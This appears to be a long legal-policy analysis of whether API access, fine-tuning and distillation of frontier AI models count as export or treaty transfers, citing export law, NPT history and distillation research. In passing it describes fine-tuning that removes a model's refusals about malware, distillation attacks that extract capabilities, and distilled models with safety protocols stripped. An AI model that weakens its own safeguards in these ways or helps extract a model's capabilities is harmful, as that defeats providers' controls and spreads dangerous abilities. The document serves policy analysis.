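When a foreigner gets access to a model inside the United States, nothing crosses the border, so the government has to rely on the deemed-export rule, which applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau explained that a release has to reveal the technology. A brief look at an item does not necessarily do that, and neither does theoretical or potential access to it. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. But the essay accepts that giving access to Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights is probably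 a release.

The essay also compares model access with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and then convert it into object code, which a computer runs. The deemed-export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code, although a skilled engineer can often reconstruct the source from it with a lot of work. If delivering object code is not a release despite this possibility, it is hard to see why giving access to a model should be one because its abilities could be copied from its answers.

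That comparison works only inside the United States. Sending object code abroad has long counted as an export, so the exclusion does not help a provider whose user is in Paris. That provider has to argue instead that an API user receives no code of any kind.

### The case for the Commerce Department

The department has not published a full legal defence, so the best arguments for its position come mostly from outside lawyers. Harvard Law Review expects it to cite distillation, in which a rival trains on enough of a model's answers to eventually gain some of the abilities the controls protect. Anthropic itself has often complained that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek have done this with its models.

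The strength of the argument depends on how many answers a developer needs. One person asking 20 questions a day would take about 137 years to collect a million answers, but 10,000 accounts controlled by one developer could do it in five days at the same rate. The risk is therefore real, but it comes from coordinated bulk collection. This is a much better reason to limit volume and check who opens accounts than to require a licence for every foreign user.

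Rozenshtein suggests a stronger argument based on the model's answers. If a model explains how to build a controlled item, or writes working code for a controlled hacking tool, the explanation or code may itself fall under the American definition of technology. Because the user receives it, this argument doesn't require showing that access revealed anything about the model.

This argument does not fit Lutnick's letter. The licence requirement applied to the two models, and the letter did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make or use. Harvard Law Review adds that answers nobody has asked for yet are at most something a user could potentially obtain, which the bureau has said is not a release. Rozenshtein thinks the department would have to defend a ban on all access as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers.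 The legal question would then depend on how serious the jailbreak was, which the two sides disputed.

The department could also argue that Congress has left it to define "export." Congress appears to have accepted the deemed-export rule, which can treat a foreign engineer's reading of a blueprint in Ohio as an export even though nothing physically leaves the country. But that rule concerns the release of technology, and Congress's acceptance of it does not easily extend to a service that releases none. On the published material, opponents of the June order have the better reading of existing American law. A narrower order that covered particular kinds of answer would have been easier to defend.

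### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering a more direct solution. On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22. The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* lists the bill as awaiting action in the Senate's banking committee, and the Senate does not appear to have passed it since. In June, Representative Mike Lawler offered the same text as an amendment to a larger bill.

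U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's access to a controlled item through a network connection, from a different location than the item. The complete House text, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), adds remote access to the activities the government may regulate, alongside exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. This new power applies only if the commerce secretary decides that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The law firm Baker McKenzie infers from this condition that some hosted software and infrastructure would be unaffected.

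Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that the department does not yet have this power. Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the Senate version, said the bureau "has no authority to require a license" when foreign firms train models on American chips over the internet. This evidence is helpful but limited, because legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt, and the views of one chamber in 2026 cannot show what Congress meant in 2018.

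It is also unclear how far the bill would cover AI models, since its sponsors were mainly worried about chips. According to *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator McCormick's office, the Senate version covers people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea who use items on the Commerce Control List through cloud infrastructure. That list no longer has an entry for model weights. The broader House version covers any item under American export jurisdiction, but someone could still argue that an API customer has access to a model's answers and not to the model.

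The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule on remote access also leaves the question open, because it concerns rented computing power and does not address whether a person who queries a model has received it. The bureau presented the rule as a way of aligning controls on remote access with those on physical shipments. It works mainly by requiring a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that will rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster points out one provision that comes closer to regulating the service itself. Data centres already serving such customers above the rule's threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

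American sanctions law, by contrast, already restricts some cloud services to Russia under a statute that covers transactions as well as exports. Treaty negotiators could likewise name remote access in the text. If they knew about these arguments and still wrote only "transfer", that would be some evidence that the clause does not cover remote access.

### Weights, answers or any access

Rozenshtein's analysis of the June letter distinguishes three things that export controls might be trying to reach. An AI treaty could be aimed at any of them, with very different results in Case D:

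- If the treaty protects the weights, API access is not a transfer. The provider would still need to stop foreign employees from obtaining a copy.
- If it protects against dangerous answers, a provider may serve foreigners but must block certain content. Most translations would be lawful, while a working attack on a power grid would not.
- If it restricts all access, every foreign account is a transfer, whatever the customer asks.

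The NPT's wording best fits a rule about weights, because it names an object and control over that object. A working attack produced by a model is dangerous, but it is not itself a frontier model. A treaty aimed at dangerous answers would need a list of forbidden content, which the phrase "directly, or indirectly" does not provide. The text could more easily support a ban on all access, since a user arguably gains control over the model. The argument about Case D therefore depends mostly on the meaning of "control".

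### What the shutdown showed about control

On 12 June, every foreign customer of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lost the use of them within hours. Legion claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5 in its complaint, as quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), but this did not keep the model available to it. A company that held the weights on its own machines could have ignored both Anthropic and the Commerce Department. Some European politicians called the power to cut off access a kill switch, and that power is a good reason to think their constituents had never received control of the models.

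The shutdown would not have undone what users had already obtained. If a foreign intelligence service had used Mythos 5 on 11 June to find 50 unknown flaws in a power company's software, it would still have known about all 50 afterward. This is a serious gap for a treaty meant to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. The lasting harm that access can cause is a reason to regulate access, but it does not show that the user controlled the model.

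Users direct a model by asking it to do things, but only in the sense that a passenger directs a taxi. The passenger chooses the destination, but the driver can refuse to go there, and few people would say that the passenger controls the car. The dictionary's "directing influence" is therefore weak support for a broad reading of control. A model's users have an even weaker claim than the passenger because one model can work for millions of them at once, and if each of them controls it, control means no more than use.

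The 1965 Soviet draft of the NPT listed control and use separately, but the final text kept only "control". An AI treaty that copied the final text would therefore give little support to the claim that letting someone use a model, without control over it, counts as transfer.

President Johnson's standard, an "explicit concurrent decision" by the nuclear power, is somewhat harder to apply. Nobody at an AI company approves each request; software checks it against rules the provider wrote earlier. The provider has decided what kinds of request to accept, which is less than an explicit decision on each one but more than a power to end the service. Under ordinary terms of service, this seems enough to say the provider still has control. That conclusion becomes less convincing as the provider gives up its power to see, refuse or stop what the customer does.

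### A subscriber, a ministry and an irrevocable contract

An ordinary foreign subscriber has very little power over the model, since the provider can change it without asking or close the account. Giving such a subscriber API access is not a transfer under either the movement test or the possession-or-control test.

Suppose a foreign ministry buys guaranteed capacity of 100,000 tokens a second, or about 8.6 billion tokens a day. That is enough for 8.6 million answers of 1,000 tokens each. The provider must keep machines available for the ministry even when other customers are waiting. This makes the ministry a much more important user, but the guarantee by itself gives it only priority access to the machines, not control over them.

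Other terms in the contract would matter more. A ministry handling secrets might want to issue its own accounts, stop the provider from recording requests, and turn off the filters that block dangerous ones. Issuing accounts would let it decide who uses the model, and without records or filters it could also decide what they use it for. The provider could then do little more than cut off access. By Johnson's standard it might still have control, since it could withdraw its consent, but it would no longer know what it was consenting to. The ministry and the provider would share control in a fairly strong sense, and the NPT does not specify whether sharing control counts as transferring it.

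Suppose the contract bars the provider from switching the model off. The provider still has the machines and could shut the model down, but only by breaking the contract. Johnson wrote of a "right or ability" to fire nuclear weapons without a nuclear power's concurrence, and this customer has the right to keep using the model without the provider's concurrence, even though it lacks the ability. Control has therefore passed under Johnson's wording, but not on a purely physical view.

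How a court would enforce the promise affects which view is more realistic. If the customer could recover only money, the provider could stop the service and pay. If a court could order the provider to continue, the customer's right would be worth much more. Legion's experience suggests that the provider's own government may be able to override the promise in either case. Since the non-transfer clause binds states, that government could argue that it had kept control even though the company had not. That defence would fail if the government had also promised not to interfere, for example in an agreement with the ministry's government.

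A notice period has a similar but temporary effect. If the provider must give 90 days' notice, the customer has a right to 90 more days of use, whatever the provider learns in the meantime. At the ministry's rate, that is nearly 780 billion tokens. An exception for emergencies would reduce the problem, as long as the provider could decide for itself what counted as an emergency.

Software customers sometimes ask for escrow, under which an outside agent holds a copy of the product and releases it if the supplier stops supporting it. For a frontier model, this would mean that switching off the API released the weights to the customer. The provider could then choose how the customer used the model, but could not deny it access. The arrangement closely resembles American plans to hand bombs to NATO allies in wartime, which Hood considers incompatible with the Non-Proliferation Treaty while it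 remains in force. It would be safer to treat the escrow agreement itself as a transfer of control, because nobody could refuse by the time the agent released the weights.

Even if none of these arrangements is a transfer, some could breach a ban, copied from Article I, on assistance. If the ministry's engineers use the model to design and debug the training of their own frontier model, the provider has helped them to make one. A seller of ordinary computers may never learn what its customers do with them, a difficulty von Staden raised in 1967, but an AI provider that records requests is much more likely to find out. That makes it easier to hold the provider responsible for help it knew about, but it might also encourage providers to stop checking how their models are used.

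### How an adapter changes a model

For the fine-tuning in Case E, providers often use a low-rank adapter, the small set of additional numbers that changes a model's original weights from W to W + BA. A very small example shows what the adapter does. Suppose W has three rows and three columns, B is a single column and A is a single row:

```
W =  2   0   1      B =  1      A =  0.5   0   −0.5
     0   1   0           0
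     1   0   2           2
```

Multiplying B by A gives a grid of the same size as W, and adding the two gives the altered weights:

```
BA =  0.5   0   −0.5      W + BA =  2.5   0   0.5
      0     0    0                  0     1   0
      1     0   −1                  2     0   1
```

The grid BA is "low-rank" because each of its rows is a multiple of A. During fine-tuning, the provider keeps the nine numbers in W fixed and adjusts only the six in B and A until the model's answers come closer to the customer's examples. This slightly reduces how many numbers need adjusting in a grid this small, but the reduction is very large in a real model.

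This adapter changes the output only when the first and last numbers in the input differ. Given (2, 1, 0), the original weights produce (4, 1, 2) and the altered weights produce (5, 1, 4). Given (1, 1, 1), both produce (3, 1, 3). In a language model, such numbers represent features of the text, so an adapter can greatly change how the model handles some requests while barely affecting others. It might improve the model's knowledge of tax law, or stop it refusing questions about malware.

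The provider can run the input through W and through the adapter separately, then add the results, so it does not have to store a complete altered model for each customer. For the input (2, 1, 0), W produces (4, 1, 2) and the adapter produces (1, 0, 2), which add up to (5, 1, 4). One copy of W can therefore serve hundreds of customers, each with its own small adapter. A customer's fine-tuned model may exist only as a small adapter file and the shared weights.

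### What the customer can take away

Companies that sell access to closed models usually keep the tuned weights on their own servers. The customer gets a name to put in its requests, and the provider uses that name to select the adapter. If the provider closes the account, the customer keeps only its training examples and any answers it has saved. Custody in this version of Case E is therefore the same as in Case D. This version also meets the condition in the American advisory opinions that the foreign user receive no code or technology.

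Services that fine-tune open models often let customers download the result. This gives away little, because anyone can already get the original weights. With a closed frontier model, it would matter a great deal which file the customer downloaded.

In the small example, a customer that downloads only the adapter gets six numbers and none of the nine in W. The customer cannot work out W from those six, because the same B and A could be used to modify any other grid of that size. The customer has custody of an adapter the provider made, but not of a working model.

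If the customer downloads the altered weights, W + BA, it has a complete model. If it also has the adapter, it can subtract BA and recover the original W exactly. The download is Case A whatever the contract calls it, and the provider could not defend itself by saying that it had delivered the customer's own model. A treaty that allowed fine-tuning services would have to require the provider to keep the full weights to itself.

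### Whether shaping behaviour is a share of control

When the provider keeps all the weights, the argument that Case E is a transfer depends on the customer's power over how the model behaves. Fine-tuning a model fits the dictionary's phrase "directing influence" better than asking it questions does, because the customer decides in advance how the model will respond to thousands of later requests, some from people who do not know about the change. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, including those the provider added to satisfy its own government.

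The nearest parallel in the NPT debate is NATO's joint nuclear planning, which the United States treated as compatible with the treaty in its 1967 answers. By that reasoning, letting a customer fine-tune a model would not count as transfer if the provider could still refuse to run it. The Soviet draft's ban on participating in control or use would have led to the opposite answer. The final text adopted neither standard, so the parallel helps show what is at stake but does not settle whether such access counts as transfer.

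If all shaping of a model counted as control, it would also be hard to limit the rule to fine-tuning. An API customer can place long instructions before every request, telling the model what role to play and what to avoid. Those instructions may change its behaviour as much as a small adapter would. If instructions count as well as fine-tuning, nearly every company that builds a product on a foreign model partly controls it, and the difference between Cases D and E largely disappears.

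A better dividing line is whether the customer can remove limits that the provider would otherwise enforce. Suppose a customer fine-tunes a model to answer questions about malware, but a separate filter checks every answer before it leaves the provider's servers. The customer has changed how the model responds but does not control what the service delivers. If the provider also turns off the filter for that customer, it can still reject the training examples, test the altered model or stop running it. If it does none of these, the customer decides how the model is used.

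Some contracts give the customer ownership of the adapter, and the provider may promise not to use it for anyone else and to delete it on request. This matters if, as Egypt argued in 1967, a transfer need not convey all the rights of ownership. But the customer owns only the changes to the model, not the model itself. That distinction is less reassuring if the original model is just below the treaty's threshold and the changes lift it above, because the customer would then own the part that makes it a frontier model, even though the provider holds all the weights needed to run it.

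## How distillation moves ability between models, and how much

In Cases F and G, the provider can close the foreign developer's accounts, but it cannot switch off the model the developer has trained on the answers. How much this matters depends on how much of the teacher's ability reaches the student. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured this fairly well for small models and narrow tasks. For commercial frontier models, most of the public figures are only counts of requests and accounts, and they come from a company that competes with the developers it accuses.

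### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

Before a language model writes each token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Asked to name a French city, a teacher might give "Paris" 70 per cent, "Lyon" 20 and "Nice" 10. These probabilities contain more information than the one word the teacher writes, and by 2015 researchers were using them to train small models to behave like large ones.

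The developer compares the two models on a piece of text and adjusts the student to reduce the difference, called the loss:

```
L(θ) = Σ_t Σ_v  p_T(v | x, y_<t) × [ log p_T(v | x, y_<t) − log p_S(v | x, y_<t) ]
```

- x is the request and y is the text of an answer.
- t is a position in the answer, and y_<t means all the tokens before that position.
- v stands for each token in the vocabulary in turn.
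- p_T and p_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to v as the next token.
- θ is the student's weights, the only numbers that training changes.

The sum over v is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. If the student gives the three cities 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the divergence at that position is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.085.

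In the on-policy version, the student generates the text and the teacher supplies its token probabilities at each position, so training corrects the student's own mistakes. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use this version in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*. They also swap the two models in the formula, so the largest penalties fall on tokens to which the student assigns high probability and the teacher assigns low probability.

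### Learning from text alone

An API usually returns text without the full probabilities. A developer can still collect the teacher's answers and train the student to find them more likely:

```
L(θ) = − Σ_t log p_S(y_t | x, y_<t)
```

Here y_t is the token the teacher wrote. If it wrote "Paris", the loss at that position is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, and training raises the student's probability for "Paris". That token contains no information about whether the teacher gave Lyon a higher probability than Nice.

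If the developer asked the same question 1,000 times, it would get "Paris" about 700 times and could estimate the probabilities from the counts. The text loss, averaged over all the answers the teacher might give, equals the probability loss plus a constant that does not depend on the student. With unlimited samples, the same student would therefore minimize both losses. In practice, most positions in a long answer occur only once in the data, so the developer sees only one of the teacher's choices at each.

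*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested both methods on small open models. Training on a teacher's probabilities passed on its preferences more consistently, and with less training, than training on its text. But text is easier to work with when the models come from different families. The researchers had to restrict the probability comparison to tokens in both vocabularies, whereas a developer can train any model on text, and can also filter, translate and reuse it.

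### What the student receives

A million answers of 1,000 tokens each contain a billion tokens, or about 4 gigabytes of English text at roughly four bytes per token. The file for a trillion-weight model is 2 terabytes, about 500 times as large. The answers therefore contain far too little data to reconstruct the teacher's weights, and ordinary answers reveal almost nothing about its architecture.

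A small collection can still have a large effect, because the student already has most of the knowledge it needs, including English and Python. If the developer had first trained it on 17 trillion tokens, the billion tokens from the teacher would add only 0.006 per cent to its training data. Those tokens train the student to use its existing knowledge as a better model would, for example to plan a program or check a proof.

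The extra training also takes little compute. Training a student with 100 billion weights on a billion tokens takes 6 × 10^20 operations, at six operations per weight per token. The 10^26 threshold in the American and Chinese rules is more than 160,000 times that.

The student learns how the teacher behaves on the kinds of requests the developer sampled. A developer that collects only programming answers gets no direct evidence of what the teacher knows about virology. Some of the student's other abilities may also improve if they depend on the same skills, but the developer cannot count on it.

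A student model also does not simply inherit what its teacher memorised. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that distilled models memorised less of their training text than models given ordinary fine-tuning, and did better on new text.

### How close students come to their teachers

Wang and colleagues, from American universities and the Chinese technology company ByteDance, began with a small artificial test. They trained a model with 100 million weights on mathematical problems needing 2 to 10 operations. They trained it further on problems needing 11 to 14 operations to make a teacher, then used the teacher to train a fresh copy of the original model, the student. On problems of 11 to 14 operations, the student gained 93 to 96 per cent of the teacher's improvement. On problems of 15 to 17 operations, which neither model had been trained on,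 it gained only 76 to 86 per cent.

Wang and colleagues then used ordinary open models, with Qwen3-32B (about 32 billion weights) as the teacher and Qwen3-8B (about 8 billion) as the student. After distillation on three sets of mathematical problems, the student averaged 99.34 per cent of the teacher's score on the two easier tests. On harder competition problems, it scored 3.73 per cent lower than it had before distillation, although the teacher was generally better at them than the original student.

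The figure of 99.34 per cent overstates how much ability distillation added, because it includes everything the student could already do. Suppose a student starts at 90 points, its teacher scores 95, and distillation brings the student to 94.4. The student now has 99.4 per cent of the teacher's score but has closed only 88 per cent of the gap. A treaty that measured copying by comparing final scores would count the student's earlier ability as copied.

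Students also combined skills poorly. In other experiments, Wang and colleagues gave a student separate teachers for two skills, such as writing code and reading long documents. The students usually improved on each skill, but on tasks that needed both they scored 18 to 24 per cent below the best teacher. On coding tasks with very long inputs, the student did about as well as before training.

These losses are avoidable. With a more capable teacher and broader training data, the student no longer lost ability on the harder problems. A developer that collects answers to many kinds of questions can therefore expect to transfer more ability than one that collects answers to a single kind.

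*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) studied distillation during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, and found that ability outside the training data was easier to improve than fit to the training data. With one teacher of only 0.7 billion weights, the student's predictions became 0.3 per cent worse on the kind of text it had trained on, but 1.6 per cent better on other text. This differs from the main result, most likely because pretraining covers many subjects and the mathematical sets covered one.

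*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that a student's results depend on its own size and training data as well as the teacher's quality, and that improving the teacher can eventually make the student worse. This happens when the teacher is so much stronger that the student can't imitate it well.

This "capacity gap" may matter less when students learn from written reasoning. In one set of tests in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), the larger of two teachers produced better or comparable students on four of five tasks.

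In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the student also received the teacher's probabilities for text the student had written. API customers rarely get these, though a provider might supply them to a partner in Case F. The developer in Case G would normally have to work from text alone, and would probably need more samples to achieve the same result.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

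Students can also pick up traits that are not visible in the teacher's answers. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. In a typical experiment, researchers instruct a teacher to love cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer containing something other than numbers and train the student, a copy of the same original model, on the rest. The student then often names the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

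The teacher's preference slightly changes how often it chooses each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that had the same frequencies, students from the Pythia family of small models still acquired 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect, while students from the OLMo family acquired only 5 to 36 per cent.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depended on training the student with a low-rank adapter of a suitable size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also usually weakened or vanished when the instructions before each request differed between training and testing.

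Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They adjusted the learning rate, the size of each training step, separately for every adapter size. With about 25,800 number lists, a student with the smallest possible adapter named the cat 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a student whose weights were all trainable. But full training could also pass on the preference with far more lists. On this evidence, the adapter strengthens the effect but is not its only cause. Tang and colleagues also produced the effect in a small model without an adapter.

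The effect is much stronger when teacher and student share a base, meaning the same original model before fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical reason: if two models start from the same weights, training one on the other's outputs tends to move it in the same direction, whatever the outputs are about. They found no transfer between models with different starting weights. Tang and colleagues did find some, by training thousands of students and comparing them with controls that had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers:

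| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise in preference among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Hidden transfer can therefore occur without a shared base, but the effect is usually small. A foreign developer that distils a closed frontier model normally has no copy of that model's base, so strong hidden transfer is unlikely in Cases F and G. It is more likely when both developers start from the same open model. The experiments also tested preferences, such as a favourite animal, and do not show that a student can learn to program from a list of numbers.

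### Anthropic's counts of accounts and exchanges

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gives the most detailed public figures on unauthorised distillation. The company accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic did not say how long the answers were, but at 1,000 tokens each they would come to about 64 gigabytes.

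Most of the requests concerned programming, software tool use and multi-step tasks. In some, Anthropic said, DeepSeek had Claude grade other answers against a set of criteria instead of supplying answers to imitate. A developer can use these grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens behaviour that scores well. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which suggests it thought the newer model was worth switching to.

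In June, Anthropic told US senators about 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges that it linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered seven laboratories based in China and raised Alibaba's total to more than 151 million exchanges. The company attributed more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot and said all the campaigns had targeted its generally available models, not Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

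An exchange with a model does not always become a training example. The Next Web reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 accounts, and presented the answers as those of its Kimi model. Moonshot could also have kept the answers for training, but the total does not show how many it used that way.

Anthropic identified the laboratories mainly from its own records, which outsiders cannot check, although it said other companies had confirmed some of the findings. It also has a commercial interest, because it sells access to Claude, competes with the laboratories it named and forbids customers to train competing systems without permission. In its February post, Anthropic used the findings to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported.

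None of this makes the counts wrong. Anthropic can count requests to its own servers better than anyone else, but it is less able to judge what happened to the answers afterwards. It asserts in the post that the laboratories' progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, but does not measure how much the answers improved any student model.

The US government made similar accusations in an advisory of 8 September from the National Security Agency and other agencies, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The article points out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures show how much distillation contributes to China's AI industry as a whole. China's Ministry of Commerce said the American accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

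### The Reuters review of Chinese documents

Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents from Chinese organisations. It found that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 17 November 2026).

Some distillation datasets are surprisingly small. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translating them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. At 1,000 tokens per example, the dataset is about 43 megabytes of text, while the model has 72 billion weights.

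Other projects used the teacher for one job. Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, then training a smaller model to organise such work.

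A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation lets a developer pay once for an expensive answer and then use it many times. Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to spread AI through manufacturing, but do not tell companies to distil American models.

These documents are good evidence that the practice is common, because the people who did the work had little reason to make it up. They are weaker evidence of how much it achieved, because a paper about distillation is likely to describe a project where it helped, and published examples may not resemble what a company does with its best model. Several of the examples also used teacher models that were no longer at the frontier by 2026.

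A US official told Reuters that Washington regarded industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters also noted that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

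### How much to credit to the teacher

A developer needs a capable model before a frontier teacher's answers are much use to it, and building one takes chips, data and engineers who know how to train large models. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, favours sanctions on companies that distil American models, but links to a New York Times report stating that a Chinese company must first build a system that is already fairly powerful.

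Imitation also becomes less reliable as tasks get longer. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026) argues that frontier models now get much of their ability from reinforcement learning, and that copying such a model's visible behaviour works badly over long tasks. Small errors accumulate, so a student that makes the teacher's choice 99 per cent of the time at each step has only a 37 per cent chance of matching the teacher through all 100 steps of a task. After the first departure, it may face a situation that none of the collected answers covers.

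This is a good argument against expecting a complete copy, but a student can finish a task without following the teacher's exact path. The developer can also run its own reinforcement learning after distillation, so that the student learns to recover from its errors. The teacher's answers may then be most valuable as a better starting point for that training.

Some of the best evidence that frontier developers benefit from teacher models is a delay that followed when access to them became harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported on 26 November that the Chinese company Z.AI had missed its planned date for GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter said this was partly because safeguards against distillation were becoming more effective, which suggests that the teacher's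 answers had been useful to Z.AI.

But the source was anonymous and did not say how much of the delay was due to the safeguards. The Business Times also reported that new American limits on computing power could push the release into 2027, and that Moonshot expected the time between its major models to double, to a year or more, if it lost all its overseas computing power. Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and said a new design let it match models three or four times its size.

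Even with complete records, the teacher's share would be hard to state as a single number. Suppose a base model scores 40 on a test. The developer's own reinforcement learning would raise the score to 55, distillation alone to 65, and the two together to 70. Distillation adds 25 points if it comes first but only 15 if it comes second, because the two methods teach some of the same things.

A developer could find even these figures only by training several versions of the same base model, with and without the teacher's answers, using the same amount of computing power for each. Researchers can afford this with a model of 8 billion weights. No company appears to have published such a comparison for a frontier model, and a company accused of copying has little reason to publish one.

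## Whether distillation is a transfer

In Cases F and G, a foreign developer trains its own model on a frontier model's answers, with the provider's permission in F and through disguised accounts in G. A government that wanted the non-transfer clause to cover these cases could argue as follows:

1. The clause exists to stop dangerous AI abilities from spreading.
2. Distillation spreads those abilities.
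3. The word "indirectly" covers other means to the same result.
4. Distillation is therefore an indirect transfer.

No government appears to have made this argument about a treaty, but some Americans make a similar one about export controls. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favours sanctions on companies that distil American models, argues that China uses distillation to get around the controls on AI chips.

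Whether the clause exists to stop abilities from spreading would depend on the treaty's preamble. The argument that distillation is a transfer could still hold if the preamble stated a different aim. If the aim were that a responsible government could always switch a frontier model off, distillation would frustrate that too, because the teacher's provider cannot switch off the student.

Distillation spreads some of a model's ability but not all of it, as the experiments with small models showed. Even the White House accepts this. In an April 2026 memorandum to federal agencies, NSTM-4, the director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, Michael Kratsios, wrote that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Asia Times. But he also warned that the developers of these models can deliberately strip out security protocols,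 ASIS International reports. Without safeguards, a distilled model could be more dangerous than the original even though it is less capable.

The weakness in the argument is the phrase "the same result". On the means reading of "indirectly", the recipient must get the model itself or control over it. Distillation gives the recipient another model with similar abilities, which only the object reading would cover. The comparison with chips has the same flaw. Distillation may reduce the number of chips a developer needs, but it does not give the developer any chips.

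### What American measures call distillation

American officials mostly call unauthorised distillation theft. According to TechRadar's *US State Department upgrades AI theft accusations*, a State Department cable accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of stealing intellectual property. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in July Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, but gave no details of how the government knew. He also said that legitimate distillation, used to make smaller and more efficient models, plays "a vital role" in innovation.

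The legal basis for calling distillation theft is less certain. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatening sanctions over distillation attacks that "cross the line into IP theft", which implies that some do not. Hansen notes that distillation is not explicitly illegal under American law. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) argues that existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets are probably not enough against large, state-backed campaigns.

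H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026, is meant to fill this gap. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reported that Congress might add it to the annual defence bill. H.R. 8283 does not appear to have become law by early December 2026, and Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November.

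The text as introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities "to replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also do at least one of the following:

- get around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
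- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- break terms of service that specifically forbid using the outputs to train another model.

The bill's title calls this theft, but a breach of contract is enough to meet the definition. The Center for Data Innovation thinks the definition is too broad because it relies so heavily on terms of service. If a treaty copied it, a provider could also change what counts as a violation of international law by rewriting its terms.

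Other measures treat distillation as a security problem. NSTM-4 commits the government to warning American companies about distillation campaigns and working with them on defences. An October bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology help counter distillation attacks (Johnson 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

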